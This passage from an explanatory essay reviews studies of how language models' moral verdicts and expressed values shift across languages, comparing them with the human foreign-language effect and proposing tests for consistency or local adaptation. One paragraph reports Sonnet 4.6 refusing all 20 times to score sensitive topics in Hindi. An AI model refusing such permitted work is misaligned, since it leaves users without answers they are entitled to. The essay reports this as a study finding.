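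This does not support the idea that a model adopts the values of the people whose language it is using. It isn't strong evidence against the idea, because with only 194 dilemmas per language, a moderate association could fail to reach significance. The study would also need to measure how well the profiles predict the choices of the people who filled them in. If they barely do, their failure to predict a model's choices tells us little about whether the model has adopted those people's values.

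The controls were uneven:

| Source of error | What the study did |
|---|---|
| Translation | One program, SeamlessM4T, chosen after native speakers compared samples from several systems. An embedding plot of a few scenarios showed that translations of the same scenario clustered together. |
| Wording | One prompt for each dataset and language, 48 in all |
| Runs | A fixed random seed and no reported repeats |

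It is unclear whether UniMoral removes the translation problem. The paper describes the scenarios as independently collected in each language, which should remove it, but also reports that English, Spanish and Russian verdicts disagreed on only 9% to 13% of them. Those percentages have a clear meaning only if the scenarios match across languages, and matching scenarios were probably translated.

The researchers also searched OLMo-2's training data, which its developers have published, for passages that appeared in the model's replies. About 3% of the words in its English replies matched a passage exactly, and the figures for other languages were similarly low. Replies whose verdicts agreed with the human labels contained no more matching text than those whose verdicts didn't. This counts against verbatim memorisation as the cause of the differences between languages, but a model can learn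 a common opinion from its training data without reproducing its wording.

### Real conversations and attitude scores

Benchmarks can't show how a model behaves when people bring it their own problems. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task. The sample covered three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

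Anthropic grouped the 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild* into 339 groups, and Claude marked each group as present or absent in every conversation. Anthropic then used a statistical method to find which values tended to appear together and place them on four axes. The axes run from warmth to rigour, from deference to caution, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution, which here means a polished and confident answer. The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

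Warmth varied most across languages. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, for example affirming people's ideas and using polite or humorous language. In English and Russian it leaned towards rigour, correcting people and asking for evidence more often. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore form different impressions of how good it is.

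The study needs no translated scenarios and measures what users receive. With so many conversations, chance is a minor concern. But different people ask for different things in Hindi and Russian, and controlling for broad topics doesn't make their requests identical. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation, and the shifts are modest. The largest shift Anthropic reports for a model is Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of that model's conversations would be more cautious than the overall average, compared with 50% for a typical model.

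The labelling may also depend on language. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but doesn't rule out remaining bias. If the labelling model classifies ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth, Claude will seem warmer in Hindi without treating anyone differently. Warmth is also different from moral judgement, since Claude can give a friendly reply and still judge that Anna was wrong. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses "values" for what Claude's behaviour reflects and does not claim that Claude holds values.

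Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that Claude may also be following different conversational norms.

An informal test published online in 2026 took the opposite approach, with identical questions and no real users. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for importance and benefit to society. The prompts were in four languages, and each prompt received 20 replies. Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less. Sonnet 4.6 in Hindi was the only combination of model and language that refused all 20 times.

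The test shows that models from two leading companies still answer differently depending on the language. Twenty replies are enough to make chance a poor explanation for large shifts, but they can't reveal a flaw in the translation. The question also combines two judgements, whether abortion is an important issue and whether it is a good thing, and a translated prompt could emphasise one more than the other. The models' similar shifts under Arabic prompts could come from Arabic text they all learned from, or from the wording of the prompt they all received.

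### People also judge differently in a foreign language

Bilingual people sometimes give different moral verdicts in their two languages. In *Your morals depend on language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one experiment with Spanish and English speakers, 18% said yes in their native language and 44% in a foreign one. Psychologists call this difference the foreign-language effect. When people only had to flip a switch to divert the trolley, about 80% said yes in either language. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (2022), a meta-analysis by Michelle Stankovic, Britta Biedermann and Takeshi Hamamura, pooled later studies and found that the effect varies between groups of bilinguals.

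A common explanation for this effect is that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Nobody concludes that a Spanish student has different values in class and at home. Similarly, a difference between languages need not mean that a model is defective or holds two moral outlooks. The human comparison doesn't show that the difference is harmless, though, since many people would regard the human effect as a bias.

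Li and colleagues compare the leniency they found in Chinese with the foreign-language effect, while noting that language models are not bilingual speakers. Their data fit the comparison poorly. If a foreign language made models lenient, switching to Chinese should affect models from Chinese companies less. In the published rates, blame on the Reddit stories fell by an average of 12 points for the five Chinese companies' models and 2 points for the other eight. On the Chinese stories, it fell by 7 and 2 points respectively. However, it isn't clear that a model trained on huge amounts of both English and Chinese has a native language.

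### One verdict everywhere, or local norms

Some people think a model should give the same verdict in every language, because what Anna did to her father is the same whether it is described in English or Chinese. A bilingual couple who each ask the model about their quarrel shouldn't get opposite answers. Language is also a crude guide to culture. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City may disagree, and a Chinese speaker may have lived in Canada since childhood.

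Others think a model should reflect local norms. Whether it is rude to refuse a gift, or selfish to move away from elderly parents, depends partly on what people in a place expect of one another. If most of a model's training data is in English, giving the same verdict everywhere may mean applying American expectations to everyone.

To claim that a model judges consistently across languages, a developer needs an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance, and a flip rate between languages that is close to the rate within each language. The developer also has to show that the questions are equally severe in both languages. If 不道德 is a more serious charge than "wrong", a model that condemns the same share of acts in both languages is harsher in Chinese. Even if the developer shows all this, the verdicts the model gives in both languages could still be bad ones.

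To claim that a model adapts to the speakers of each language, an evaluator also needs data from people. Native speakers of each language would judge the same scenarios, and the evaluator would compare the differences between the groups with the model's differences between languages. Suppose Chinese speakers condemn Anna 20 percentage points less often than English speakers do, but condemn a son who moves away from his parents 15 points more often. An adapting model should also be more lenient about Anna in Chinese than in English, and harsher about the son. A model that is six points more lenient in Chinese about everything isn't adapting, even if Chinese speakers are more lenient on average.

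So far there is little evidence of such adaptation. Hämmerl and colleagues found that differences between languages in their models didn't match differences between countries, and *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* found no more divergence where institutions should matter than where they shouldn't. These results, along with the sparse associations in *One Model, Many Morals*, suggest that cultural sensitivity is a poor default explanation for an unexplained difference.

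Asking a model for advice may give different results from asking it for verdicts. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) took 55 World Values Survey items on which countries differ widely and put them to Claude Sonnet both as direct questions and as realistic requests for advice. Repeating this in several languages could show whether a model that repeats local opinion in a survey also follows it when giving advice. Developers would still have to ask users what they want, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet know which kinds of variation its users would welcome.

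Evaluators can also vary the language and the place separately, by setting Anna's story in Chicago or Chengdu and presenting each version in English and Chinese. If the model is following local norms, its verdict should depend mainly on the city. If the verdict depends mainly on the language, two neighbours in Chicago, one asking in Chinese and the other in English, will get different answers about the same event, which is hard to defend as respect for local norms.
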